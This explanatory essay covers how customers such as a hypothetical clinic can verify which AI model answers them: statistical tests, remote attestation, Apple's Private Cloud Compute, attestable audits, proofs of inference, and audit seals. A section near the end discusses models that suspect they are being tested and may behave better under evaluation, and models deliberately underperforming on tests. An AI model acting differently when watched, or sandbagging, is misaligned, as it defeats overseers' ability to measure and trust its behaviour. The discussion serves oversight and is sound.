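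A flagged service may still be honest, because software and hardware differences also affect the output. Cai and colleagues ran two models on their own computers with the randomness turned off and compared the answers with those from several API services. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

How seriously to take a flag depends on how common altered models are among similar services. Using the 77.4% detection rate and a 5% rate of false alarms,

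P(altered | flagged) = 0.774p / (0.774p + 0.05(1 − p))

where p is the share of such services that have altered the model. If p is 1%, as it might be for established companies, a flag means a 14% chance that the model is altered. If p is 50%, as it might be for anonymous resellers, the chance is 94%.

The test also has trouble with providers who cheat only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in a sample with answers from a compressed model, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest service. With smaller models, it caught compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed copy. But a provider who substitutes only a fifth of the answers gives up most of the savings, so the test still limits the fraud. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating what share of requests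 went to a substitute, and tests the method on 16 models from ten families.

If a developer doesn't release a model's weights, the only genuine answers available for comparison come from the developer's own API. A match shows that a reseller offers the same model as the developer, but not that the developer still offers the model that did well in the clinic's chosen test. To check that, the clinic would need to compare new answers with ones saved at the time of the test.

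### Signed weights and remote attestation

Cryptography offers a more direct check. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which the developer stores in files. The developer can sign a list of the files' hashes, along with the model's name and version, much as the laboratory signed its water report. Anyone who downloads the model can check their copy against the list.

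Model signing works well for a clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. If the clinic uses a model through an API instead, it never receives the weights, so the provider could publish a correctly signed model while running another one.

Remote attestation addresses this by having the server's hardware sign a statement of what the server has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a service that does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor.

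1. When the server starts, the processor measures the core of the operating system, which means that it hashes the code. That code then checks the rest of the software on the disk.
2. The program that runs the model hashes the weights as it loads them, and confirms that the hash is the right one for the model's name.
3. The program creates a key pair inside the protected environment and keeps the private key there.
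4. The processor signs a report of the measurements with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The report is tied to the program's public key.
5. The clinic's software checks the signature, compares the measurements with published values, and encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the private key can read them.

The key from the third step lets the clinic confirm that its questions go to the server in the report. Without it, a provider could show the clinic a report from a server running the real model and then answer from a different one. The check also prevents the provider from using the real model only for questions it recognises as tests, because every question travels over the checked connection.

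If the program and the weights are public, anyone can calculate the correct hashes. If the weights are secret, outsiders can confirm only that the hash published for a given model name stays the same from day to day. The clinic can connect that hash to a test result only if the testers recorded the hash.

Attestation slows a server down, but Cai and colleagues think the larger problem is that providers have to choose to offer it, and a provider that substitutes models has a strong incentive not to. The protected server processed less than 3% fewer tokens per second than an ordinary one when 64 requests arrived at once, and about 15% fewer with a single request.

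A simpler method could be enough for customers of resellers. If the developer signed every answer together with the question and the model's name, a reseller could not pass off another model's answer as GPT-5's to anyone who checked the signature. This would require no special hardware, but customers would have to trust the developer about which model had answered.

### When two models count as the same

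Suppose the clinic's software accepts only the hash of one downloadable model with 70 billion weights. In March the provider compresses the weights by rounding each one from 16 bits to 8, which cuts the files from about 140 gigabytes to 70. This changes the hash, so the clinic's software no longer connects.

The patients might never have noticed a difference. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish original models' answers from those of compressed copies, and all four did about as well as chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different developers' models apart about 98% of the time. One 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

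In April the provider restores the original weights but adds a line to the system prompt: "Keep replies short and do not suggest seeing a doctor." The hash matches again, so the clinic's software connects, but patients who need urgent care may now get dangerous replies.

| Change | Hash of the weights | Possible effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | Changes | Often too small to notice |
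| Updating the model with further training | Changes | Anything from slight to large |
| Rewriting the system prompt | Stays the same | Can be large |
| Limiting how long the model reasons | Stays the same | Worse on hard problems |

The hash of the weights is therefore an unreliable sign that the model is still the same, because it is too strict in March and too loose in April.

The provider could include the system prompt and the settings in the measurement. That would expose the April change, but the hash would also change whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt. If the software warned the clinic's staff each time, they would probably learn to ignore it, as people did with certificate warnings. And if the provider keeps the prompt secret, a new hash shows that something changed but not whether patients are worse off.

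Somebody therefore has to judge which changes matter. The developer could sign a list of approved versions, which would be convenient but would leave the judgement to a company with an interest in frequent updates. The clinic could instead hire someone to repeat the medical test after every change, which would cost more but would measure what the clinic cares about.

### Trust in the hardware makers

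Cai and colleagues acknowledge that attestation requires trust in the hardware manufacturer's integrity instead of the provider's honesty. A user who cannot inspect a chip has little choice but to trust its maker, which certifies the keys that sign the reports and may also help check the reports. When the security company CENSUS examined protected servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips on Google's cloud, it used Intel's and NVIDIA's own services to validate the reports.

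In 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections by placing fairly cheap equipment between the processor and its memory. In some cases they extracted keys that could be used to forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

That is a reasonable answer for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears criminals breaking in over the internet. It is less reassuring when the worry is model substitution, because the company with a reason to cheat may own the servers or have physical access to them. With one extracted key, it could sign false reports about unprotected servers, at least until the manufacturer revoked the key. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence from a provider with a lot to lose from being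 caught than from an anonymous reseller.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known use of remote attestation for AI is meant to protect users' data, not to identify the model. Apple's phones and computers handle simpler AI tasks themselves and send harder ones to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request, delete it afterwards and never let Apple's staff see it.

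A phone does not simply take Apple's word for this.

1. It gets a list of available servers and checks the certificate of each one.
2. It checks that each server's measurements match a software release in a public transparency log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
4. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

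To record what people ask in secret, Apple would have to put the software that did so in the log. Apple also promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it. Researchers may therefore be able to examine a release only after phones have begun to trust it, and may discover a bad one too late for its first users, as happens with false website certificates.

In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers researchers some of the source code, a program that runs the server software on a Mac, and rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. This is delegated verification on a large scale, provided some researchers take part.

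*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) that did not rely on Apple's account. The researchers confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but found that the live service did not always follow the documentation. Devices present tokens to show that they may use PCC. Apple's published code checks the signature on one kind of token, but the servers accepted that token with the signature blanked out. Devices could also use a "one-time" token between two and five times. These faults concern who may use the service and do not by themselves reveal anyone's requests, but they show that inspecting published code is no substitute for testing the live service.

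The researchers also could not rebuild Apple's software from source and compare the result with what Apple ships, because Apple does not release all the code. Even summarising an email can involve PCC's servers, but the researchers found that devices don't tell users when a request goes there and have no setting to keep every request on the device.

PCC's attestation provides little evidence of the model's quality. Apple says model files have the same protection against tampering as the code, so a server should not be able to load altered weights. But the program Apple gives researchers runs demonstration models, and Apple offers no API for outsiders to test the real model. To test it, Dittmar and colleagues had to turn off security protections on a Mac, build their own chat program, and get around Apple's usage limits by collecting tokens from several devices.

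They then gave the model MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge that Apple had also used. When they asked the questions in the style Apple described in 2024, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. The researchers suspected that their settings differed from Apple's, but could not rule out that Apple had tested a slightly different model. To check that the model had not changed between December 2025 and early March 2026, they repeated some of the questions and got the same results. They had to identify the model by its answers even though the software was listed in a public log.

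Protecting users' data is different from identifying the model that answers them. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* new models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini, some of which would run on Google's cloud with NVIDIA chips. Apple said its core requirements for PCC "remain exactly the same". That may be true of privacy, but people who kept using the same features could get answers from a different model.

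The expansion also affects whom users have to trust. The security firm Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys that signed the reports. For components on Google's cloud that could leak user data, Apple now requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent makers, so an attacker who extracts one maker's key should no longer be able to forge the whole report. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware, which makes it harder to slip in a compromised machine. However, Apple still decides which software the phones will accept.

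Apple had also planned for physical attacks from the start. It photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them, and it limits what a successful attacker could gain. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers, and the system that chooses them does not know who is asking. Someone who broke into one server could read a small share of requests but could not target a particular person. This protects privacy well, but it would do less against model substitution, because a cheat does not need to target a particular customer.

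Other companies have built similar services, including Google's Private AI Compute. Google says that an outside auditor has validated the design and that deeper independent verification will follow. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), noted gaps in its coverage, including parts of the attestation between Google's systems. A user who hears only that experts have audited the service would not learn about these gaps.

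### What people make of the claim

In McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, about 7% of 966 Americans had heard of a trusted execution environment before taking part. The researchers asked them to imagine joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would protect their data with one. Most participants read one of several short explanations and then answered true-or-false questions.

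In the first of two surveys, participants got 86.5% of the questions about the technology's features right, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. 87.2% knew that the research or development team could see their data, but only 57.2% realised that the same people could steal it for personal gain. Someone guessing would get half of such questions right. Some participants also believed that the technology guarantees correct results. A clinic that made this mistake might assume that an attested model is accurate.

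The explanations that worked best avoided technical terms and named a specific threat, such as malicious software elsewhere on the computer. In the second survey, adding a page of frequently asked questions improved people's understanding of what the technology does, but made them more likely to get some questions about its limits wrong.

Which explanation people read had little effect on whether they wanted to use the product. In each group, between 20% and 22.4% said they definitely would. In the second survey, 80.3% of those who had received information about the technology said its use made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52.3% of those who had not. But the informed group felt no safer than the other about the people who would handle the data. Many participants had asked about those people or about what would happen to the data later, and an attestation of the server's software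 can't show either. One participant was suspicious of the name, "especially with the words 'trusted environment'".

McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about this technology are best left to experts. Apple's phones already work that way, refusing to send data if the check fails, without asking the user to decide. The clinic's software could likewise refuse to send data to an unexpected model. But the clinic would still have to decide which model to expect, and it would need a test result it can trust to make that decision.

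## Proving an AI evaluation result

The clinic chose its model for a score on a medical test, which it probably read on the developer's website. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a developer who keeps a model's weights secret can publish any score it likes, and outsiders have to trust it. An independent auditor could run the test instead, but the developer doesn't want to hand over weights that a rival could copy, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over questions that the developer could use to train its next model.

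*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test on the model inside a trusted execution environment, which neither the model's owner nor the test's owner can look into.

### A secret model and a secret test

Their scheme works as follows. An enclave here is one such protected environment on a rented server.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test, which consists of the questions and a program that marks the answers.
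2. An enclave starts from public software and produces a remote attestation report, as described earlier.
3. The developer and the auditor check this report. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the test, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single score. It signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
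5. When a customer later wants to use the model, a second enclave fetches that statement, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and shuts down if they differ from the tested ones.
6. The customer sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the score.

Only one number leaves the enclave in the fourth step, so a dishonest auditor can leak very little of the weights, and a dishonest developer can leak very little of the questions. The last step gives the customer evidence. If a model with an excellent safety score tells a patient to ignore chest pain, the clinic can take the signed answer to the regulator, and the developer can't plausibly claim that another model wrote it.

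### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the scheme on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run large models. They therefore used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed its 8 billion weights to 4 bits each. The table compares runs of 500 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, in three settings.

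| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, model not compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The same work cost 21.7 times as much on ordinary processors as on the GPU. Using the enclave multiplied that cost by another 2.2, bringing the total to about 48 times the GPU cost. The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, and most of its extra cost came from having to rent a larger machine.

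At these rates, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58, compared with 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. A developer could afford that for an occasional safety test, but would find it much harder to justify for every answer to every customer, which the sixth step requires.

The scheme lets a developer test a compressed copy of a model and serve the original to customers. An enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The statement doesn't guarantee that the two behave alike. Here the copy scored 7.5 points lower, though the team says this was partly because the two models could take in different amounts of text. A score that is too low only makes the developer look worse, but on a safety test, compression could just as well make the copy look better than the model customers get.

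GPUs with their own protected mode should remove most of the extra cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use, and the protected server that Cai and colleagues measured already did much better. One obstacle in 2025 was that the protected mode did not work across several GPUs at once, which the largest models require.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false score harder to pass off but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose that each maker's protection has an independent 5% chance of failing. With three makers,

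- chance that all three fail, so that someone could forge every result: 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%
- chance that at least one fails, so that someone could copy the weights: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A customer who requires matching results from three makers is very safe from forgery. But the developer is then nearly three times as likely to lose its weights as it would be with one maker, and may well refuse.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

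South and colleagues replace the enclave with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic steps that a proof can cover. The developer then runs the test normally and, for each question, produces a proof that the secret weights with a certain hash give the model's answer. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

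The developer has to decide how much to reveal. If it publishes every answer the model gave, outsiders can look for problems the test was not meant to find. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that does much better on white and male faces. But a rival could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead prove only the final score, which keeps the answers private but also hides this kind of imbalance.

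After the test, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. A provider that picks another model for 20% of its answers would fail at least one of 20 random challenges with probability

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

if the substitute's answers differ from the real model's. Cai and colleagues' statistical comparison could hardly detect substitution at that rate. Challenges do require the provider to keep a record of each answer, including any random choices the model made.

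In 2024 the method was far too slow for large models. South and colleagues' largest language model had 250,000 weights, about 1/32,000 as many as Llama-3.1-8B. One proof took about 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took under three seconds. Each token the model generated needed its own proof, so proving the results of a 1,000-question test with one-letter answers would have taken about 32 days on one computer.

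### Large models in 2026

Proofs have since become much faster to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model and prove that each response came from it.

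Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes FlashProve and his own rival system, also called Sable. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' toolkit | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
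| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |

A FlashProve proof normally covers only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. This is a serious limit for a chatbot, but it is enough for a multiple-choice test, where each answer is one letter. At the speed in the table, one GPU could prove 1,000 such answers in under three hours.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the cost of ordinary use. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6 cents per 4,096 tokens, so 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64. As with enclaves, the overhead may be acceptable for an occasional test even if it would be too high for everyday answers.

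Sable covers a whole reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. He intends Sable for models that anyone can already download. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden.

Both systems prove results for a slightly different model from the one developers usually serve. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can change with the hardware or with the number of requests that arrive together. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, so the systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Test scores change less, with the converted versions of two newer models scoring within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on a mathematics test.

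Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a proof applies to a stand-in, not the model that answers customers. Solberg's solution is to serve the stand-in, which his software does at 79% of the speed of a common compressed format when 32 requests arrive at once. Song's system instead leaves the model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the work and still pass, and Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

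Many important tests are also harder to prove than multiple choice. A coding test requires running the program that the model wrote, and South and colleagues note that proving this step without revealing the code would be much harder. If the model uses outside tools, the score also depends on what the tools return, which Song's proofs do not cover. An enclave can run the marking program next to the model, however complicated that program is. Protected hardware is therefore the more practical choice in 2026 for a large secret model and an elaborate test, at least for people who accept the hardware's maker as a root of trust.

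### Signing the whole model card

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, training and test results. A reader has to trust the developer for all of it. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses enclaves to sign the parts that a computer can measure. One enclave can report the proportion of women in a set of training data, a second can train a model on that data, and a third can measure the model's accuracy. Because each signed statement contains the hashes of the files involved, a reader's software can link the statements and confirm that an answer came from a model that was trained on certain data and achieved a certain score.

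Duddu and colleagues tested this on six small models, the largest with 14.7 million weights. The models' tasks included classifying film reviews as positive or negative and predicting whether a person in a photo was under 30.

A signed card can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how someone defined its terms. One of the fairness measures that Duddu and colleagues use is

gap = |P(refused | group A) − P(refused | group B)|

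if the model decides, for example, who gets a loan. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would have a gap of about zero, and an enclave would correctly sign a nearly perfect fairness result. Customers might take it to mean that the bank treats people as they deserve.

Duddu and colleagues rely on a trusted organisation, rather than hardware, to certify that a set of test data suits its purpose. Such a certificate is based on an expert's judgement, so a reader has to decide whether to trust that expert, as Goldman's novice does.

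### One model, several correct scores

The prototype's results show how much the choice of test matters. The enclave reported 51.4% on MMLU, but about a tenth of the model's answers were unusable because they weren't single letters, as instructed. Leaving those out raises the score to 57.4%. The GPU version scored 58.9%, and Schnabl and colleagues cite a published result of 66.7% for a test that put five worked examples in each prompt. An enclave could sign any of these figures, and the attestation would be accurate.

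Chance matters too. When the team ran the same compressed model on more processor cores, it scored 48.6%, a difference they attribute to the random element in how the model chooses its words. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. For a score p on n randomly chosen questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.514 × 0.486 / 500) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

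The signature fixes the figure of 51.4% exactly, which may make it seem more precise than it is.

A developer could also run the test repeatedly and publish the best result. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average. The transparency log would reveal this only if it recorded every run, including those the developer abandoned, and someone counted them.

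The toxicity results show even more clearly how a signed score can mislead. Schnabl and colleagues gave three compressed versions of the model 500 prompts each and had another AI system judge whether the replies were toxic. The most heavily compressed version produced 10 toxic replies, while the others produced 12 and 11. It also gave the largest number of unusable answers on MMLU. A difference of one or two toxic replies could easily be due to chance, but a customer who compared only the signed toxicity rates would have picked the worst of the three versions.

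The clinic faces a similar problem because exam questions have one correct letter, whereas a worried patient may leave out the most important symptom, and a good reply might have to ask about it. South and colleagues write that a signed evaluation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". For the clinic, 500 real messages marked by its own doctors might be more useful than a proven score on a licensing exam.

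### Questions the model has already seen

A score can also be too high because the questions, with their answers, were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the answers and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It will score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

A proof would confirm the 68%, though the clinic's patients, whose messages are new, would get the 60% model.

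An auditor who tests a model through an ordinary API shows the developer every question, and the developer could train on them before the next audit. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the questions enter the enclave encrypted and never leave it. This secrecy does not help if the auditor took the questions from a website that the developer had already copied.

When a test is secret, outsiders can see only its hash. They can tell that two models were given the same test but not whether the test was any good. South and colleagues call results on a private test "information-free in a vacuum", though they see uses for them, such as comparing two models. In Attestable Audits the regulator has seen the questions, so the public has to rely on the regulator's opinion of them.

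In principle, an enclave could also check whether test questions had leaked into the training data. It would receive the data and the secret test, count the questions that appear in both, and sign the number, without showing either side the other's files. It would miss reworded questions. To prove that it had supplied all the data, the developer would also have to train the model in an enclave that signs a hash of the data, as in Duddu and colleagues' training statements. Llama 4 Maverick is about 27,000 times as large as the biggest model in their experiments.

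### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Llama 4 Maverick had already been the subject of a dispute about scores. When Meta released it in April 2025, the company advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

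A model called Llama 4 Maverick had won real votes, and Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. This was therefore closer to a true report that many people misread than to a false one, as with the certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky.

A signed result would have contained the hash of the tested weights. Anyone who downloaded the released model could have hashed it, found that the hashes didn't match and asked why. But most readers would have seen only the name and the ranking. Few people noticed a wrong country code beside PayPal's name, so few would compare hashes. The check would have been useful if software had made it, for example if the download site had hidden any score measured on different weights.

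Such a rule would also hide the scores of harmless variants, like compressed copies. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, because the developer can submit the variant to be tested separately.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing the exact model that customers use may still give the wrong result if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The British AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

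Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects 96% of test cases, the measured rate will be

0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its true rate there will be close to 5%, which is 25 times the measured 0.2%. An enclave would still sign the 0.2% figure, and the calculation behind it would be correct.

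The 96% does not show that Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act exactly as it would have anyway. But an auditor who sees good behaviour in nearly all cases can't easily tell whether the model is safe or is being careful because it expects to be examined. Schnabl and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, where models deliberately do badly in tests, which could hide a dangerous ability.

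Keeping the questions secret from the developer doesn't solve this, because the model has to read them. Evidence from ordinary use would be more helpful. Customers could let an auditor examine some of the signed answers from the sixth step of Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, which would show how the tested model behaves with real users. The clinic would have to share patients' messages, so it would need the patients' consent or a way to remove private details.

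### False reports and mix-ups

Attestation is useful even without solutions to these problems. It makes inventing a score much harder, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also prevents honest mistakes, such as confusing two audit results or installing the wrong version of a model. If the clinic's supplier loads last year's model by accident, the hash won't match and the enclave will shut down before a patient gets an answer, without anyone at the clinic needing to know what a hash is.

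Attestation could also have helped customers of the resellers whose Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse on medical questions than Google's. If an attestation had tied Google's score to the model's weights and settings, a reseller that had changed either could not have claimed that score to customers whose software checked the attestation.

Attestation could also help investigate the common complaint that a model has become worse since its launch. If the weights and settings still have the same hashes, the cause must be something else, perhaps harder questions or higher expectations. If the hashes differ, the customer has a good reason to ask for a new test.

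A proven score is therefore worth having, especially from a provider with little reputation to lose. But a dishonest developer that can no longer lie about its result on a hard test can look for an easier test, or for an auditor who will choose one. So the clinic has to ask who picked the test and who paid for it, as well as whether the signature is valid.

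## Audit reports and certificates for AI companies

Besides the model's exam score, the clinic's patients depend on the developer to keep their messages secure and act quickly when it discovers a dangerous fault. An auditor can look into this by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff. Suppose the developer sends the clinic an audit report that finds no serious problems and carries the auditor's digital signature.

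### What the signature leaves open

The signature shows that someone with the auditor's key signed exactly this file, and a timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date. The developer can't have deleted an embarrassing paragraph after the file was signed, but it may have withheld a second, worse report.

The clinic still doesn't know whether the auditor saw enough of the company, knew what to look for, or felt free to report it. Suppose that one company in five has a serious problem, and that a company without one always gets a clean report. If the auditor overlooks a serious problem with probability m, then

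P(problem | clean report) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

Approval from a careful auditor who misses 10% of problems reduces the chance of a problem from 20% to about 2%, while approval from a hurried one who misses 60% reduces it only to 13%. If the auditor approves every client, the clinic learns nothing from the report, even though the signature is just as valid.

Cryptography can help a little to show what access the auditor had, since a server could sign a record of which model they tested and for how long. A professional body could sign a certificate of the auditor's competence, but the clinic would then have to trust that body's standards. Independence is the hardest to prove, because an auditor can sign a false statement that they have no conflict of interest as easily as a true one.

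### The TRUSTe seal

AI audits are too new to have much of a track record, but website privacy seals, an older kind of certificate, have one. In the late 1990s TRUSTe, then an American nonprofit, began awarding seals that websites could display where customers registered or paid. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them.

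Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites by entering a different email address in every form it found and counting the messages that followed. The software also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and another certifier, BBBOnLine.

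| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. For TRUSTe the opposite was true:

P(seal | trustworthy) / P(seal | untrustworthy) ≈ 0.17% / 0.38% ≈ 0.45

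A shopper who knew these figures and then saw the seal should have lowered the odds that the site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but the seal was a reason for slightly more caution.

The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads. This comparison matters because sites with many features have more ways to fail an automated test, which could have made TRUSTe's members look worse than they were. Edelman disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so an independent replication would be useful.

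SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe used different criteria, however. TRUSTe had no rule against bundling spyware with a download or sending hundreds of emails a week. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and signing up brought 485 emails a week to a single test address. So some sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have earned their seal under TRUSTe's rules, but those rules did not cover things many customers would have wanted to know.

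A dishonest site may gain more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust. If the certifier checks little, the dishonest site can get the seal just as easily, so dishonest sites apply more often. Economists call this adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year, so it earned money by approving a site and nothing by refusing one. Edelman cites a TRUSTe fact sheet listing only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

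In theory, customers should learn to ignore such a seal, and websites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some customers learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.41% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had no record of sites' earlier behavior and assumed it had not changed.

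TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that its process was rigorous and that 12% of applicants did not earn certification. Those claims don't contradict Edelman's finding, because a certifier can reject many bad applicants and still end up with members who are less trustworthy than average. Even if every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, so were 5.4% of the accepted ones, which would make about 17% of all applicants untrustworthy.

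BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to their local Better Business Bureau, an organisation that handles complaints about companies, and to have a satisfactory record there. Its members were less often untrustworthy than other sites, but only three of them were, so the difference was not statistically significant. The process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman counted, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

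In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with the privacy certification company TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it advertised, and that it had let members keep calling it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 but did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The following March, the FTC (2015) finalized an order forbidding TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process.

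Cryptography could have prevented some of this. If each seal had been a signed certificate that expired after a year, browsers could have hidden the seals TRUSTe failed to renew. But TRUSTe could have renewed every certificate without checking anything.

### The dispute over Delve

Customers of software companies, including AI start-ups, often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies get these reports. In spring 2026 a former client, writing in *Delve* under the name DeepDelver, accused the company of hosting web pages that listed security measures its customers had never put in place.

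The anonymous posts also alleged that Delve produced fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were fronts for dubious foreign firms, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's founders denied this and said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Inc. reported that Delve said the reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. It also reported that several clients, including the AI company Lovable, were moving to other platforms.

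Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve's chief executive conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site. Delve said it was dropping substandard auditing firms from its network and offering customers free new audits. These events do not prove the fraud that the anonymous author alleged.

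Checking signatures would not have settled the dispute. If an auditor gives 100 clients the same text with only the names changed, all 100 signatures are valid and no two hashes match, so someone has to read the reports side by side to notice the copying.

The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which does not mention Delve, warns that some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has asked its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, to look for warning signs such as identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes for different clients. A reviewer with concerns may compare about five files from different partners, because one is often not enough to reveal the problem. A customer who receives a single report can't make that comparison.

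### Four levels of AI audit

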